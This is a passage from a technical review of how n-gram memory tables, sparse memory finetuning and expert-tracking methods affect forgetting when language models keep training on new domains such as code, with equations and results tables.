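The table's rows for rare phrases mattered most. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The", the title's first word, and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens in "Pianoplayers". The researchers estimated each row's importance from its gate, its size and how strongly the model amplifies it. Among the two-token rows in the second block, those that appeared over 1,000 times in a sample of 115 million tokens accounted for 32% of reads but only 3.8% of the total importance. A frozen table might therefore do more to preserve obscure names than to preserve everyday prose,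 which makes up most of the average loss.

The tables may help with more than facts. Cheng and colleagues found larger gains on some reasoning tests than on most knowledge tests, and the score on a set of Python problems rose from 37.8% to 40.8%. They suggest that looking up a phrase means the lower layers don't have to work out its meaning and can start harder processing sooner. The vectors in the fifth layer of their model were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the model without tables.

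Switching off a table is an imperfect test of what it stores, because the other layers trained with the table in place and removing it also disrupts them. This disruption makes results on more complex tasks harder to interpret, so Cheng and colleagues concentrated on facts and reading comprehension.

A large drop in performance after closing the gates can overstate how much a table's learned contents matter. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) compared an image generator that had learned its table with one trained from scratch around a fixed table of random numbers. The model with the random table was only 0.10 worse on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better. Yet closing the gates in a trained model raised FID to 115, which is very poor. Most of the benefit came from having the extra pathway, and the learned contents added little.

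Random rows contain no facts, so this result doesn't carry over directly to DeepSeek's language models. But a random row can act as a label for a phrase, and the layers above could learn which facts go with the label. In that case, the facts would be stored in the weights of those layers, which training on code can change, even though removing the table would make the model answer wrongly.

In smaller test models, the Qwen Team found that adding a table lowered average loss by 0.044 nats, from 1.585 to 1.541. Most of that gain came from the extra parameters. When the team removed experts to make room for the table, the largest improvement was 0.005 nats. Both results compare separately trained models, so they show how much a table helps a model learn. A trained model that lost its table would probably get worse by more than 0.044 nats, because it has learned to depend on the table.

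### Metis-1.6: a table that the model did not use

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a case in which removing the table made almost no difference. Vollmer, working alone, trained two language models called Metis-1.6 on about 805 billion tokens, then trained them further. The larger model had 10.2 billion parameters, plus 1.77 billion in a table modelled on Engram's. The table used eight hash functions for pairs of tokens and eight for triples, and each function pointed to about 1.73 million rows.

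During the initial training, the gates in both models almost closed. Their final average values were between 0.0001 and 0.0031, depending on where the table's output entered the network. Vollmer then deleted the tables and tested the models on 44,684 tokens of text from the later training stages. The loss changed by less than 0.002 nats in every version tested. In the released version of the larger model, it fell by 0.0006 nats, so the model was very slightly better without its table. Vollmer released both models without the tables.

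Vollmer gives two explanations. The first is that the table had so few rows for so much text that common and rare n-grams often collided in the same row, so the retrieved vectors were noisy and the model did better to ignore them. The second is that the table was redundant. The first two layers were Mamba-2 layers, which use a short convolution to combine each token with the three before it, so the model had processed local phrases before it read the table.

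Neither explanation is entirely convincing. Cheng and colleagues found that loss fell steadily as they increased an Engram table from about 258,000 to 10 million slots, a range that includes the size of Vollmer's table. But they trained on only 100 billion tokens, so their tables had fewer distinct phrases to store. Against the redundancy explanation, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a layer with short convolutions before its table, and its designers still found the table useful.

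A difference in the gates may matter more. In simplified form, the gate in Metis-1.6 is

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot q}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right),$$

where $q$ is a learned vector and $b$ a learned number. Neither depends on the rows that the model has just retrieved. Engram's gate compares those rows with the context, so it can reduce the effect of a vector that belongs to a different phrase. In Metis-1.6, the gate had no way to detect a collision. It could filter out bad rows only by also shutting out good ones in similar contexts, and lowering $b$ closed it everywhere at once. Collisions would do much more harm in this design.

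Vollmer also discovered that the models had been trained with a different optimiser from the one intended, and warns that every conclusion about their design depends on the optimiser used. Vollmer still plans a successor, with a table of 50 billion parameters.

Freezing the memory table in Metis-1.6 would have protected almost none of the model's ability to predict text, even though it would have kept all 1.77 billion of the table's parameters unchanged. Anyone who plans to rely on a frozen table to prevent forgetting should first delete the table from a copy of the model and measure how much the text loss rises. They should also test rare facts separately, since an average over ordinary text could miss them.

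### NGM: a memory without training

A memory does not need a learned table at all. Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, built one from the token embeddings that a finished model already has. For each n-gram, NGM averages the embeddings of its tokens:

$$m_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} E(x_{t-j}),\qquad h \leftarrow h + \lambda\sum_n \max\big(0,\cos(h,m_n)\big)\,m_n .$$

$E(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the memory. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. If the hidden state has a cosine of 0.3 with the average for "a good", NGM adds $0.3\lambda$ times that average. If the cosine is negative, it adds nothing. NGM does not use hashing, so it has no collisions. But averaging ignores word order, so "a good" and "good a" produce the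 same vector.

Qu and colleagues added NGM to six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points, with most of the benefit in areas such as programming and science questions. On PopQA, the models gained only 0 to 0.3 points, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points without its tables. These small gains make sense because averaging the embeddings of "Alexander", "the" and "Great" adds no new information about who Alexander was.

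NGM's memory stays fixed only while the model's embeddings do. Training the whole model on code would change the embeddings, and therefore every vector in the memory, unless the memory used a saved copy of the old embeddings. The gate has no learned weights, but its value would still depend on the hidden state, which training could change. Qu and colleagues kept the whole model frozen and did not test retention, so their results do not show whether NGM would help a model remember earlier text after training on code.

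### A test of retention after code

The closest experiments put new learning into the memory and freeze the rest of the model, so they do not show what a fixed table retains while the network around it learns code. Wu trained only the rows of Qwen's table, and *When to Adapt* (2026) describes a method that adds a memory to a frozen Qwen3-4B and trains only that memory on a new domain.

A direct test would start with a model that has learned to use its table while training only on ordinary text. Researchers would then train several copies on code, without replay, until every copy reached the same held-out loss on code.

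| Version | Frozen during the code phase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing |
| Frozen table | The table's contents |
| Frozen memory path | The table's contents, $W_K$, $W_V$, the convolution, the token embeddings and the first layer |
| Frozen lower part | The token embeddings and the first layer only |

Comparing the frozen memory path with the frozen lower part would show how much of any benefit came from the memory. Two further models would need their own text phase, one with no table and one with a table of random numbers frozen from the start. If the model with random numbers retained text as well as the model with the learned table, the table's learned contents would not explain the retention.

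The researchers should measure how much each model relies on its table, both before and after the code phase:

$$\text{reliance} = L_{\text{text}}(\text{table off}) - L_{\text{text}}(\text{table on}).$$

If reliance fell from 0.30 to 0.10 nats (invented figures) while the stored vectors stayed frozen, the model would be getting only a third as much benefit from the same vectors. Recording the gates on a fixed sample of text would help to show why. If the gates had closed, the model would be adding less of each vector. If they were as open as before, the later layers would probably be responding to the vectors differently.

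The researchers could also check the ordinary version with little compute by restoring the original table after the code phase and measuring the text loss again. A large improvement would mean that changes to the rows had caused much of the forgetting. If the loss hardly changed, freezing the table would have prevented little forgetting. This could easily happen, because most Python syntax uses different n-grams from prose.

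None of these versions protects the output matrix, where Han and colleagues found much of the forgetting in their experiments. In the seven settings where training was stable, they removed between 39% and 68% of forgetting by raising $\epsilon$, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, for that matrix alone. A larger $\epsilon$ shrinks the updates Adam makes in response to tiny gradients. Damage to the output matrix might hide the effect of the table, so using the same adjustment in every version would make that effect easier to see.

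The text loss should also be measured separately for words that complete names or set phrases and for words that depend on the meaning of a whole paragraph. Engram's results suggest that a frozen table would help most with the first group, such as the word after "Alexander the", and least with the second. If the version with a frozen memory path forgot as much as the version with a frozen lower part, even on names and set phrases, the damage would have to be in the layers above.

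## What is lost when the memory table is updated?

When training updates only the rows of a model's memory table, the model's predictions can change only for text that makes it read a changed row. In published tests, this usually damaged a model's general abilities much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. But several of the models learned less, and training on new tasks still reduced performance on earlier tasks that used the same rows.

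### A table of counts

Suppose a language model were a table of counts. Its row for "a good" records how often each word has followed that phrase. In 100 examples from ordinary text, "idea" came next 80 times, so the row gives "idea" a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22 nats. The table is then updated with 100 more examples from code comments, where the next word is "split" or "default" but never "idea". The probability of "idea" falls to 80/200, or 0.4, and its loss rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Rows for phrases that never appear in the code keep the same counts, so the loss on text predicted from those rows doesn't change.

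The total damage depends on how often text reads each changed row:

$$\text{forgetting} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j .$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of text tokens that the table predicts from row $j$, and $d_j$ is the average rise in loss on those tokens. If the table uses the row for "a good" once in every 1,000 text tokens, and none of the words that followed "a good" in text follow it in code, the row adds 0.0007 nats to the average text loss. Chu and colleagues credit French with observing as early as 1991 that forgetting comes from overlap between a network's representations, and that sparser representations reduce it.

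A count table also protects the rows with the most counts. If text had supplied 10,000 examples of "a good", the 100 from code would have raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Rows trained by gradients have no such record of past use, so with Adam, a row used a million times during training on text can change as much as one used ten times.

Some language models do use tables of counts. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, counted which tokens followed each run of up to five tokens in a large general corpus. Their models look up the likeliest next tokens and add a weighted sum of those tokens' output embeddings to the input. After training, the researchers mixed in counts from mathematics, medicine or law:

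$$S = 0.75\,S_{\text{general}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{domain}} .$$

Loss on tasks in all three domains fell without any further training. However, a word with a general score of 0.8 drops to 0.6 if it is missing from the domain row. In a pure count table, that drop would raise the loss on the word by 0.29 nats, but here the scores are only used as input to the model, so the actual increase could be smaller. The general table stays intact, and setting its weight back to 1 undoes the change.

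### Changed rows in a transformer

In a transformer with an n-gram table, attention carries the effect of a changed row forward to later tokens. In *Delta N-gram*, Wu derives a bound for a model in which everything except the table stays frozen:

$$D^2 \le C\sum_j m_j\,\lVert\Delta T_j\rVert^2 .$$

$D$ is the typical change in the model's final vector, $m_j$ is the average number of times a passage reads row $j$, and $\Delta T_j$ is how far the row has moved. $C$ depends on the frozen network. The bound assumes that the network responds smoothly, an assumption that fails when a small change sends a token to different experts. But if a passage reads no changed rows, the model's predictions for it stay exactly the same.

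Updating the memory table usually affects at least part of a long passage. If one token in 100 reads a changed row, and these tokens occur at random, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Experiments on editing facts support the overlap argument. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 changes to facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with an n-gram table, and compares several editing methods. Two of them simply trained table rows. One trained only the rows read at the end of the subject's name, and the other trained the rows for every token in the prompt. With a prompt such as "Alex works for", the second method also changes rows for common phrases.

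| Method | Edited facts correct | Reworded versions correct | Unrelated facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Rows at the subject only | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Rows at every token | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

EngramEdit, the researchers' own method, generates several wordings of each fact and finds one set of row changes that works for all of them, with a larger penalty for changing rows that belong to short or common n-grams. Over 92% of its new errors on unrelated facts involved changed rows. This would be weaker evidence that the edits caused the errors if the model had also read changed rows for most of the unrelated questions it still answered correctly.

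The drawback of narrow addressing is that the model can use a new fact only if it reads rows that store it, and a reworded question may lead it to other rows. A method that avoids overlap with old text may therefore also keep the model from using what it has learned. For about 2% of the reworded questions, the model read none of the rows changed for the fact, and these questions accounted for half of EngramEdit's failures on rewording.

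### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced the feedforward network in the middle layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory table of about a million slots. The model finds slots by comparing its hidden vector with learned keys, instead of hashing the last few tokens. It reads the 32 best matches for each of four separate queries.

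Training every slot that a batch reads still caused forgetting, because some of those slots help with syntax and other general work. Lin and colleagues therefore trained only the slots that the new data used unusually often. They ranked them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}.$$

$c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$. $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general web text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that read slot $i$.

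In an invented example, a batch makes 10,000 reads. One slot receives 50 of them and appears in 10 of 1,000 background batches, so it scores 0.023. Another receives 200 but appears in 900 background batches, so it scores 0.002. The first slot is a better place to store something new, even though the batch reads it less often.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Each batch contained rewordings of a single fact, and sparse memory finetuning changed the 500 highest-scoring slots. The model then answered questions from a separate set, NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 11% of its original value with sparse memory finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full finetuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

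Part of the gap came from the optimiser. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that worked best for each method, which was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the memory and AdamW for the others. When all three used AdamW, the memory still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. With SGD, in the run where LoRA learned most, its score on NaturalQuestions fell by roughly a third, from about 0.14 to 0.09, but it reached only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with over 0.7 for the memory.

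The choice of which slots to update also affected forgetting. When the researchers ranked slots by how often the batch read them and ignored the background text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Using the new trivia questions as the background also increased forgetting, because the ranking no longer identified the slots needed for general text.

### A smaller test with WikiText

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (May 2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 60,000 medical exam questions, then measured the model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This test is closer to the question of how much earlier text is retained after training on code, because it measures how well the model still predicts ordinary prose.

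Each of three layers was given a memory of 16,384 slots, of which at most 512 were trained at each step. A second rule for ranking slots was also tested, which used KL divergence to compare a slot's share of reads in the new batch with its share in background data.

| Method | Medical accuracy | WikiText perplexity | Change in text loss (nats) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | | 25.6% |
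| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | −0.03 | 25.5% |
| Sparse memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | −0.03 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, KL, adjustable strength | 37.8% | 13.14 | 0.00 | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | +0.16 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | +0.36 | 16.3% |

With the original TF-IDF rule, the model barely learned or forgot anything. The KL rule gave about half of LoRA's improvement with no rise in text loss. In the fourth row, training could also adjust how strongly each memory affected the model. This version learned more medicine and still predicted WikiText as well as the original, but its trivia accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

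The small improvements on WikiText may not come from the medical training, because the researchers had first prepared the new memories on 50,000 chatbot responses and did not separate the effects of the two stages. If the preparation had lowered text loss by 0.10 nats (an invented figure), a final change of −0.03 would mean that medical training caused 0.07 nats of forgetting. The researchers also did not stop LoRA early, at the point where it had learned as much as the sparse memory.

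Replacing feedforward networks with memories worked badly. Text loss ended 0.23 nats higher than the original model's, and medical accuracy rose by only about a point. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their model with its memory in place. The same team, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, had relied on replacement in an earlier version, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026). They found that the better ranking rule for retention depended on which questions the model was learning.

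### When the table does the damage

Storing new information in a table does not guarantee less forgetting. In *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) added an n-gram table to Qwen3-0.6B and trained the table on telecommunications questions mixed with general data. They also trained the rest of the model, but at one-fiftieth of the table's learning rate.

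| Model | Telecommunications score (English) | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.6 | 48.9 |
| With the table | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| Same model, table switched off | 27.9 | 49.7 |

The model with the table learned more than the one with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also forgot more. Switching the table off restored general knowledge, so the harm came from what the table added to the hidden vectors. Switching it off also removed everything the model had gained in telecommunications. The gate should have blocked the table's output on general questions but did so only partly. Turning the table on only for telecommunications raises the same difficulty as turning LoRA's weights on only for code.

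### Measuring drift in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu compared table updates with LoRA in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Wu trained the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic, with 5,000 examples of each. The first version updated only the table rows looked up for the current examples, the second used one LoRA adapter for all seven languages, and the third merged a new adapter into the model after each language.

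Wu measured how far training had moved the vectors for 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems that were not in the training data:

$$\text{drift}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x\lVert h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}}.$$

$h(x)$ is the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last token of prompt $x$. If every vector turned by 15 degrees and kept its length, the drift would be 26%.

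| Result after seven languages | Table rows | One adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Drift on code | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Change in mathematics loss (nats) | −0.012 | −0.100 | −0.087 |
| Change in code loss (nats) | −0.002 | +0.080 | +0.025 |
| Average rise in loss on the first six languages (nats) | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Final accuracy on the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

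Training the table hardly changed the model's loss on mathematics or code. Drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed between 21% and 26%, because later updates partly reversed earlier ones. With a single adapter, this drift rose from 46% to 97%.

However, more drift does not necessarily mean more damage. The single adapter moved the mathematics vectors furthest, yet its loss on the reference solutions fell the most. When the model with this adapter wrote its own solutions, it solved only 32 of the 128 problems, down from 71, though much of this drop came from answers in a format that the scoring software could not read. The model with the updated table solved 68.

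The table retained the languages it had just learned no better than the single adapter did. Each language after the first shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including rows for the chat template that every example uses. Mathematics and code problems seldom used the rows that changed, but questions about the earlier languages often did, so by the overlap argument we would expect more forgetting of those languages.

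The model also learned less when the table was trained. After training on Northern Sami, it inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly, compared with 31 or 32 with the adapters. The adapters had far more trainable weights, though, and Wu ran only one seed and one order of languages. An earlier run on Llama 3 8B, with a new table that started at zero, gave a similar pattern. Updating the table affected the model least on general inputs, while merged adapters kept the learned languages best.

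### Delta N-gram

Wu then developed Delta N-gram, the method described earlier, which adds a removable patch $\Delta$ to the frozen original table $T^0$. A small network called the writer, with 4.1 million weights, looks at new text and proposes a target vector $v_a$ and a strength $\beta_a$ between 0 and 1 for each row that the text reads. If a block of text reads row $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the update is

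$$\Delta_j \leftarrow (1-w_j)\,\Delta_j + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{a}\beta_a v_a,\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_a \beta_a .$$

If the patch for one number in a row is currently 0.2, and two reads give targets of 1 and 0 with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, then $w_j$ is 0.4 and the new value is $0.6\times0.2+0.25$, or 0.37. The result always lies within the range of the old value and the targets, so repeated writing cannot make the patch grow without limit. Gradient descent trains the writer beforehand, but storing new text afterwards needs no gradients.

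Wu tested two writers on the same seven languages. The plain writer processes new text with an empty patch, while the delta writer processes it with everything stored so far.

| Result | Gradient updates | Plain writer | Delta writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change on the first six languages after learning (points) | −7.29 | −0.26 | −0.52 |
| Change in correct answers from storing each language's examples (of 448) | not reported | −12 | −7 |
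| Correct answers at the end (of 448) | 255 | 125 | 129 |
| Average drift on mathematics and code | 21% | 33% | 31% |

A change of −0.26 points is one answer out of 384. But the model had almost nothing to forget, because storing the examples had made it slightly worse at inflecting words. Even on the stored examples, it answered only 23% to 25% correctly. The first row of the table is therefore very weak evidence of how well the patch would retain a skill that the model had really learned.

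A test on news gives better evidence of retention, because the writers were trained on raw text and are better suited to predicting text than to answering questions. Wu used the plain writer to store an early report of an event, then measured the loss on a later report of the same event. Across 64 events, loss was 0.068 nats lower than with an empty patch and 0.024 nats lower than with a report of a different event. After the writer had stored 16 unrelated articles, these advantages fell to 0.063 and 0.013 nats. The patch therefore kept most of its advantage over an empty one, but only about half of the benefit specific to the event.

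A smaller prototype shows that low forgetting does not require low learning. Wu trained the prototype's writer on question answering. The prototype stored all 16 facts and still recalled them all after a second round of writing. Gradient updates to the same table also learned all 16 at first but kept only two to four. But when Wu reworded the questions, the prototype answered only two correctly, the same number as with an empty patch. After 16 rounds of writing, it recalled only 19 of 64 facts.

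### Eight rows that caused most of the drift

Because Delta N-gram stores every change in a known row, Wu could trace the drift to its source. All the mathematics prompts ended with "Solution:" and a new line, and every language example contained "Input:" and a new line. These strings end in the same two tokens, so both kinds of prompt read the same eight two-token rows. The three-token rows were different, and the writer had never changed the ones for "Solution:".

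All 35,000 examples updated each of the eight shared rows. In the plain writer's final patch, the changes to these rows were 4 to 10 times as large as the original rows. The update rule stops a patch from exceeding the writer's targets, but nothing limits the size of those targets relative to the original row.

Resetting the eight rows removed over 98% of the mathematics drift in the layer that reads the table. At the top of the network, drift fell from 42% to 19% with the plain writer and from 40% to 27% with the delta writer. Wu measured drift at the last token of the prompt, where the model reads these rows, so the original figures probably overstate the drift at other tokens in the same problems.

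The drift had also helped on the mathematics solutions, where loss with the plain writer had fallen from 0.904 to 0.846 nats. Resetting the rows returned it to 0.902. Frequent reading and large changes make a row risky to update, but the effect on loss also depends on the direction of the change. Wu proposes limiting each patch to a fixed multiple of its original row. Nobody has tested how much of the benefit this limit would preserve.

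### Low forgetting, low learning and code

Delta N-gram was stable on the seven languages almost entirely because it learned little, and low learning probably also explains some of the small WikiText change in the medical experiment. Lin and colleagues' model learned the new facts well, so low learning does not explain their results. Their test supports updating only selected rows, but it involved 1,000 facts, and they list coding among the harder skills not yet tried.

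None of these experiments trained a model on ordinary text and then on a large code corpus. Nestor, the column-based model described earlier, was trained on code after web text, but its sparse parts are experts, not table rows. A code corpus would also change far more of a table than Wu's seven languages, which together touched only 0.21% of Qwen's rows.

Qwen's table has about 20 million rows for each of its 16 hash functions. If a code corpus contained 20 million different pairs of tokens, and the hash spread them evenly at random, training on it would leave only 37% of the rows for pairs unchanged. The model reads eight of these rows for a phrase in prose, and all eight would be unchanged only about once in 3,000 times. Many of the changed rows might have moved very little, but the model would read some of them for almost every sentence. Choosing which rows to train and limiting how far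 they move would then matter more than the sparse addressing.

Researchers could measure this overlap before training, because the hash depends only on the tokens. They would hash samples of text and code, then count how often lookups for the text land on rows that the code would change. This would show how much of the text is exposed to changes, but they would need a training run to measure how much the loss on that text rises.

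## What do these results imply for lifelong learning?

A language model that never stops learning can forget some things, as long as it recovers quickly when an earlier kind of data returns. The harm from forgetting therefore depends on how often domains recur, which a single switch from text to code doesn't test. In the longest published experiments, replay and similar methods greatly slowed forgetting but didn't stop it, and small models also became slower at learning anything new.

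### What should the predictor minimise?

One possible goal is a low average loss on every domain the model has met. If there are $N$ domains and the weights after $t$ tokens are $\theta_t$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{retention loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(\theta_t).$$

Another is a low loss on the tokens that actually arrive:

$$\text{stream loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

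The weights carry the index $t-1$ because the model predicts each token before learning from it.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learning system should aim to maximise its average reward over an unlimited time with limited computation. For a predictor, the reward can be the negative of its loss. Under this goal, forgetting something that never recurs does not reduce the reward.

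Suppose a model alternates between text and code. Each time text returns, the model's loss on it starts 0.45 nats higher than before the switch to code, and the excess fades linearly to zero over 10,000 tokens. The total excess loss per return is half of 0.45 times 10,000, or 2,250 nats. If the model then stays on text for a million tokens, the excess averages 0.00225 nats per token. If the domains switch every 10,000 tokens, and returning to code adds as much loss as returning to text, the average is 0.225 nats per token, a hundred times higher. A retention test just before each return would measure 0.45 nats of forgetting in both cases.

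Suppose a method prevents this forgetting but makes every prediction 0.01 nats worse, perhaps because it slows learning. The method lowers the stream loss only if stays are shorter than 225,000 tokens.

The stream loss assumes that the model keeps learning while people use it. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so their excess loss on text would stay at the full 0.45 nats per token. Even a model that keeps learning would have an average excess of 0.44 nats on a 500-token question about history after a long stretch of code. Someone who rarely asks such questions would hardly affect the stream loss but would get poor answers every time.

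### One frozen predictor per domain

A system that keeps a frozen text model and a frozen code model, and learns only which one to trust, loses almost nothing. This reference case comes from prediction theory, where each predictor is called an expert. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) shows how to combine experts when the best one changes over time.

Each expert $i$ has a weight $v_i$, and the weights sum to one. The combined prediction is $p(x)=\sum_i v_i\,p_i(x)$. After seeing the next token, the algorithm raises the weights of the experts that predicted it well, then shares a little weight equally among all $n$ experts:

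$$v_i' = \frac{v_i\,p_i(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad v_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v_i' + \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second step stops any weight from falling close to zero, so an expert can regain weight when its domain returns. The switching rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the algorithm shares at each step.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, give a version of the resulting guarantee. For each stay of $s$ tokens after the first, the extra loss compared with using the right expert throughout is at most

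$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln n + (s-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With a switching rate of 1/1000, the first term is 6.9 nats, and choosing between two experts adds at most 0.7. The forgetful model in the invented example lost 2,250 nats on the same return to text. If the code model is 2 nats per token worse on text than the text model, the text model regains over 90% of the weight within five tokens.

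The last term is the extra loss from always being ready to switch, about 0.001 nats per token here. The best $\alpha$ is roughly the number of switches divided by the number of tokens, so it is lower when switches are further apart. The table gives the extra loss in nats per token. The figures for the experts are upper limits.

| Tokens per stay | Forgetful model | Two experts, $\alpha$ = 1/1000 | Two experts, best $\alpha$ |
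|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00225 | 0.00101 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 | 0.225 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 |

With a large library of experts, $\ln n$ matters more. For 20,000 experts it is 9.9 nats, and the original method can incur up to that much extra loss at every switch, even when it returns to an expert that had a high weight before. Bousquet and Warmuth share the weight according to past weights instead of equally. If text has made up a third of the stream, the text model's average past weight is about a third. Returning to it then adds a loss of about $\ln 1000 + \ln 3$, or 8.0 nats, instead of up to 16.8. In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012) compare the original method to a weak restart, because the method always mixes in a little of the starting weights.

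Bousquet and Warmuth tested this with 20,000 simulated experts, using squared error and no text. Every 200 steps, the best expert switched to another in a group of three. Their method recovered faster than the original method whenever an earlier expert became best again. When ten experts took turns being best, it did slightly worse than the original during the first cycle, when each expert was new, and better from the second cycle on. The simplest version stores only the current weights and the average of past weights, so remembering what worked before takes very little space.

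### What separate predictors give up

The experts themselves take up much more space. A hundred domains need a hundred models, and all of them have to run on every token. A new domain also needs a new model, so returning to a domain is easy only if the library already covers it.

Frozen experts can't improve, either. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) ask whether experts that keep learning should each learn from the whole stream or only from their own part of it. In their example, the data are a block of ones, a block of zeros, then another block of ones. The expert estimates the chance of a one from the counts so far, adding one to each count.

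If each block has 100 symbols (an invented length), an expert that has learned from everything so far starts the third block by giving a one a probability of 0.50, and its total loss over that block is 53 nats. An expert that learned only from the ones starts at 0.99, and its total loss is 0.7 nats. Learning from everything is better when the data share one overall pattern, because every example then helps. Text and code fall between these two cases. A code model that never learns from new prose won't forget how to predict Python, but it also won't get better at predicting comments.

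Separate experts also handle frequent switches poorly. Suppose a Python file alternates between code and comments every 20 tokens. With a switching rate of 1/1000, the guarantee allows up to 0.38 nats of extra loss per token, and the best switching rate lowers this only to 0.23. A single model trained on both can use the comment marker to change its predictions at once. Expert tracking can return to an earlier domain with little extra loss when domains last for thousands of tokens, but it is a poor design for documents that mix them.

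### Memory half-life over 100 tasks

In lifelong learning, one language model has to cover every domain, without a separate copy for each. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long one model retains what it learns. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, without keeping any earlier examples, and tested its recall of every earlier set after each new one. They measured exact answers, so the results can't be converted into a rise in text loss.

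They measured memory half-life, the number of later tasks after which average recall has fallen below half its initial level. They tried three ways of preserving old answers: self-generated replay, a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the new questions, and an EWC-like penalty for changing important weights. They combined these with either one LoRA adapter for all tasks or a new adapter for each task, merged into the model afterwards.

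| Questions | Half-life, plain fine-tuning | Half-life, best single method | Half-life, best combination | Average recall after 100 tasks, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 1 | 4 | 19 | 23% |
| Fictional facts | 1 | 6 | 32 | 42% |
| Real questions | 2 | 11 | 44 | 55% |

Combining methods improved recall by far more than the sum of their separate gains. On the real questions, self-generated replay and merged LoRA separately raised final recall by a total of 13.9 points, but using them together raised it by 46.9 points. The models learned each new set almost perfectly, so low initial learning does not explain the differences.

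Every curve was still declining after 100 tasks. The averages in the last column are close to the 27%, 41% and 51% that exponential decay would produce if recall halved every 19, 32 and 44 tasks, respectively. If the same decay continued, even the model with the longest half-life would never hold more than about 64 tasks' worth of answers, however many it had learned. This extrapolation suggests that slowing forgetting is not enough to let a model accumulate knowledge without limit.

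All the methods also substantially reduced accuracy on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. One variant of LoRA, which changes the weights in separate directions for each task, preserved much more of this general ability on two of the datasets but hardly improved recall of the 100 tasks. A method that preserves recent facts well may therefore still damage the model's original abilities, which are closer to the ordinary text prediction that matters here.

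### Eleven years of web pages

The results are more encouraging when each new batch of data resembles the last. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of English web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They used 110 billion tokens for the first month and, in the longer runs, about 2.9 billion for each later month.

They compared these models with a series of seven that they retrained from scratch, roughly one every two years. The table shows how much the loss differs from that of the last of the seven, which trained on all the months together. The differences are in nats per token, averaged over the sequence, and a positive number means worse prediction. These differences don't measure backward transfer, which would compare a model's loss with its own earlier loss.

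| Training | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | +0.007 | +0.007 |
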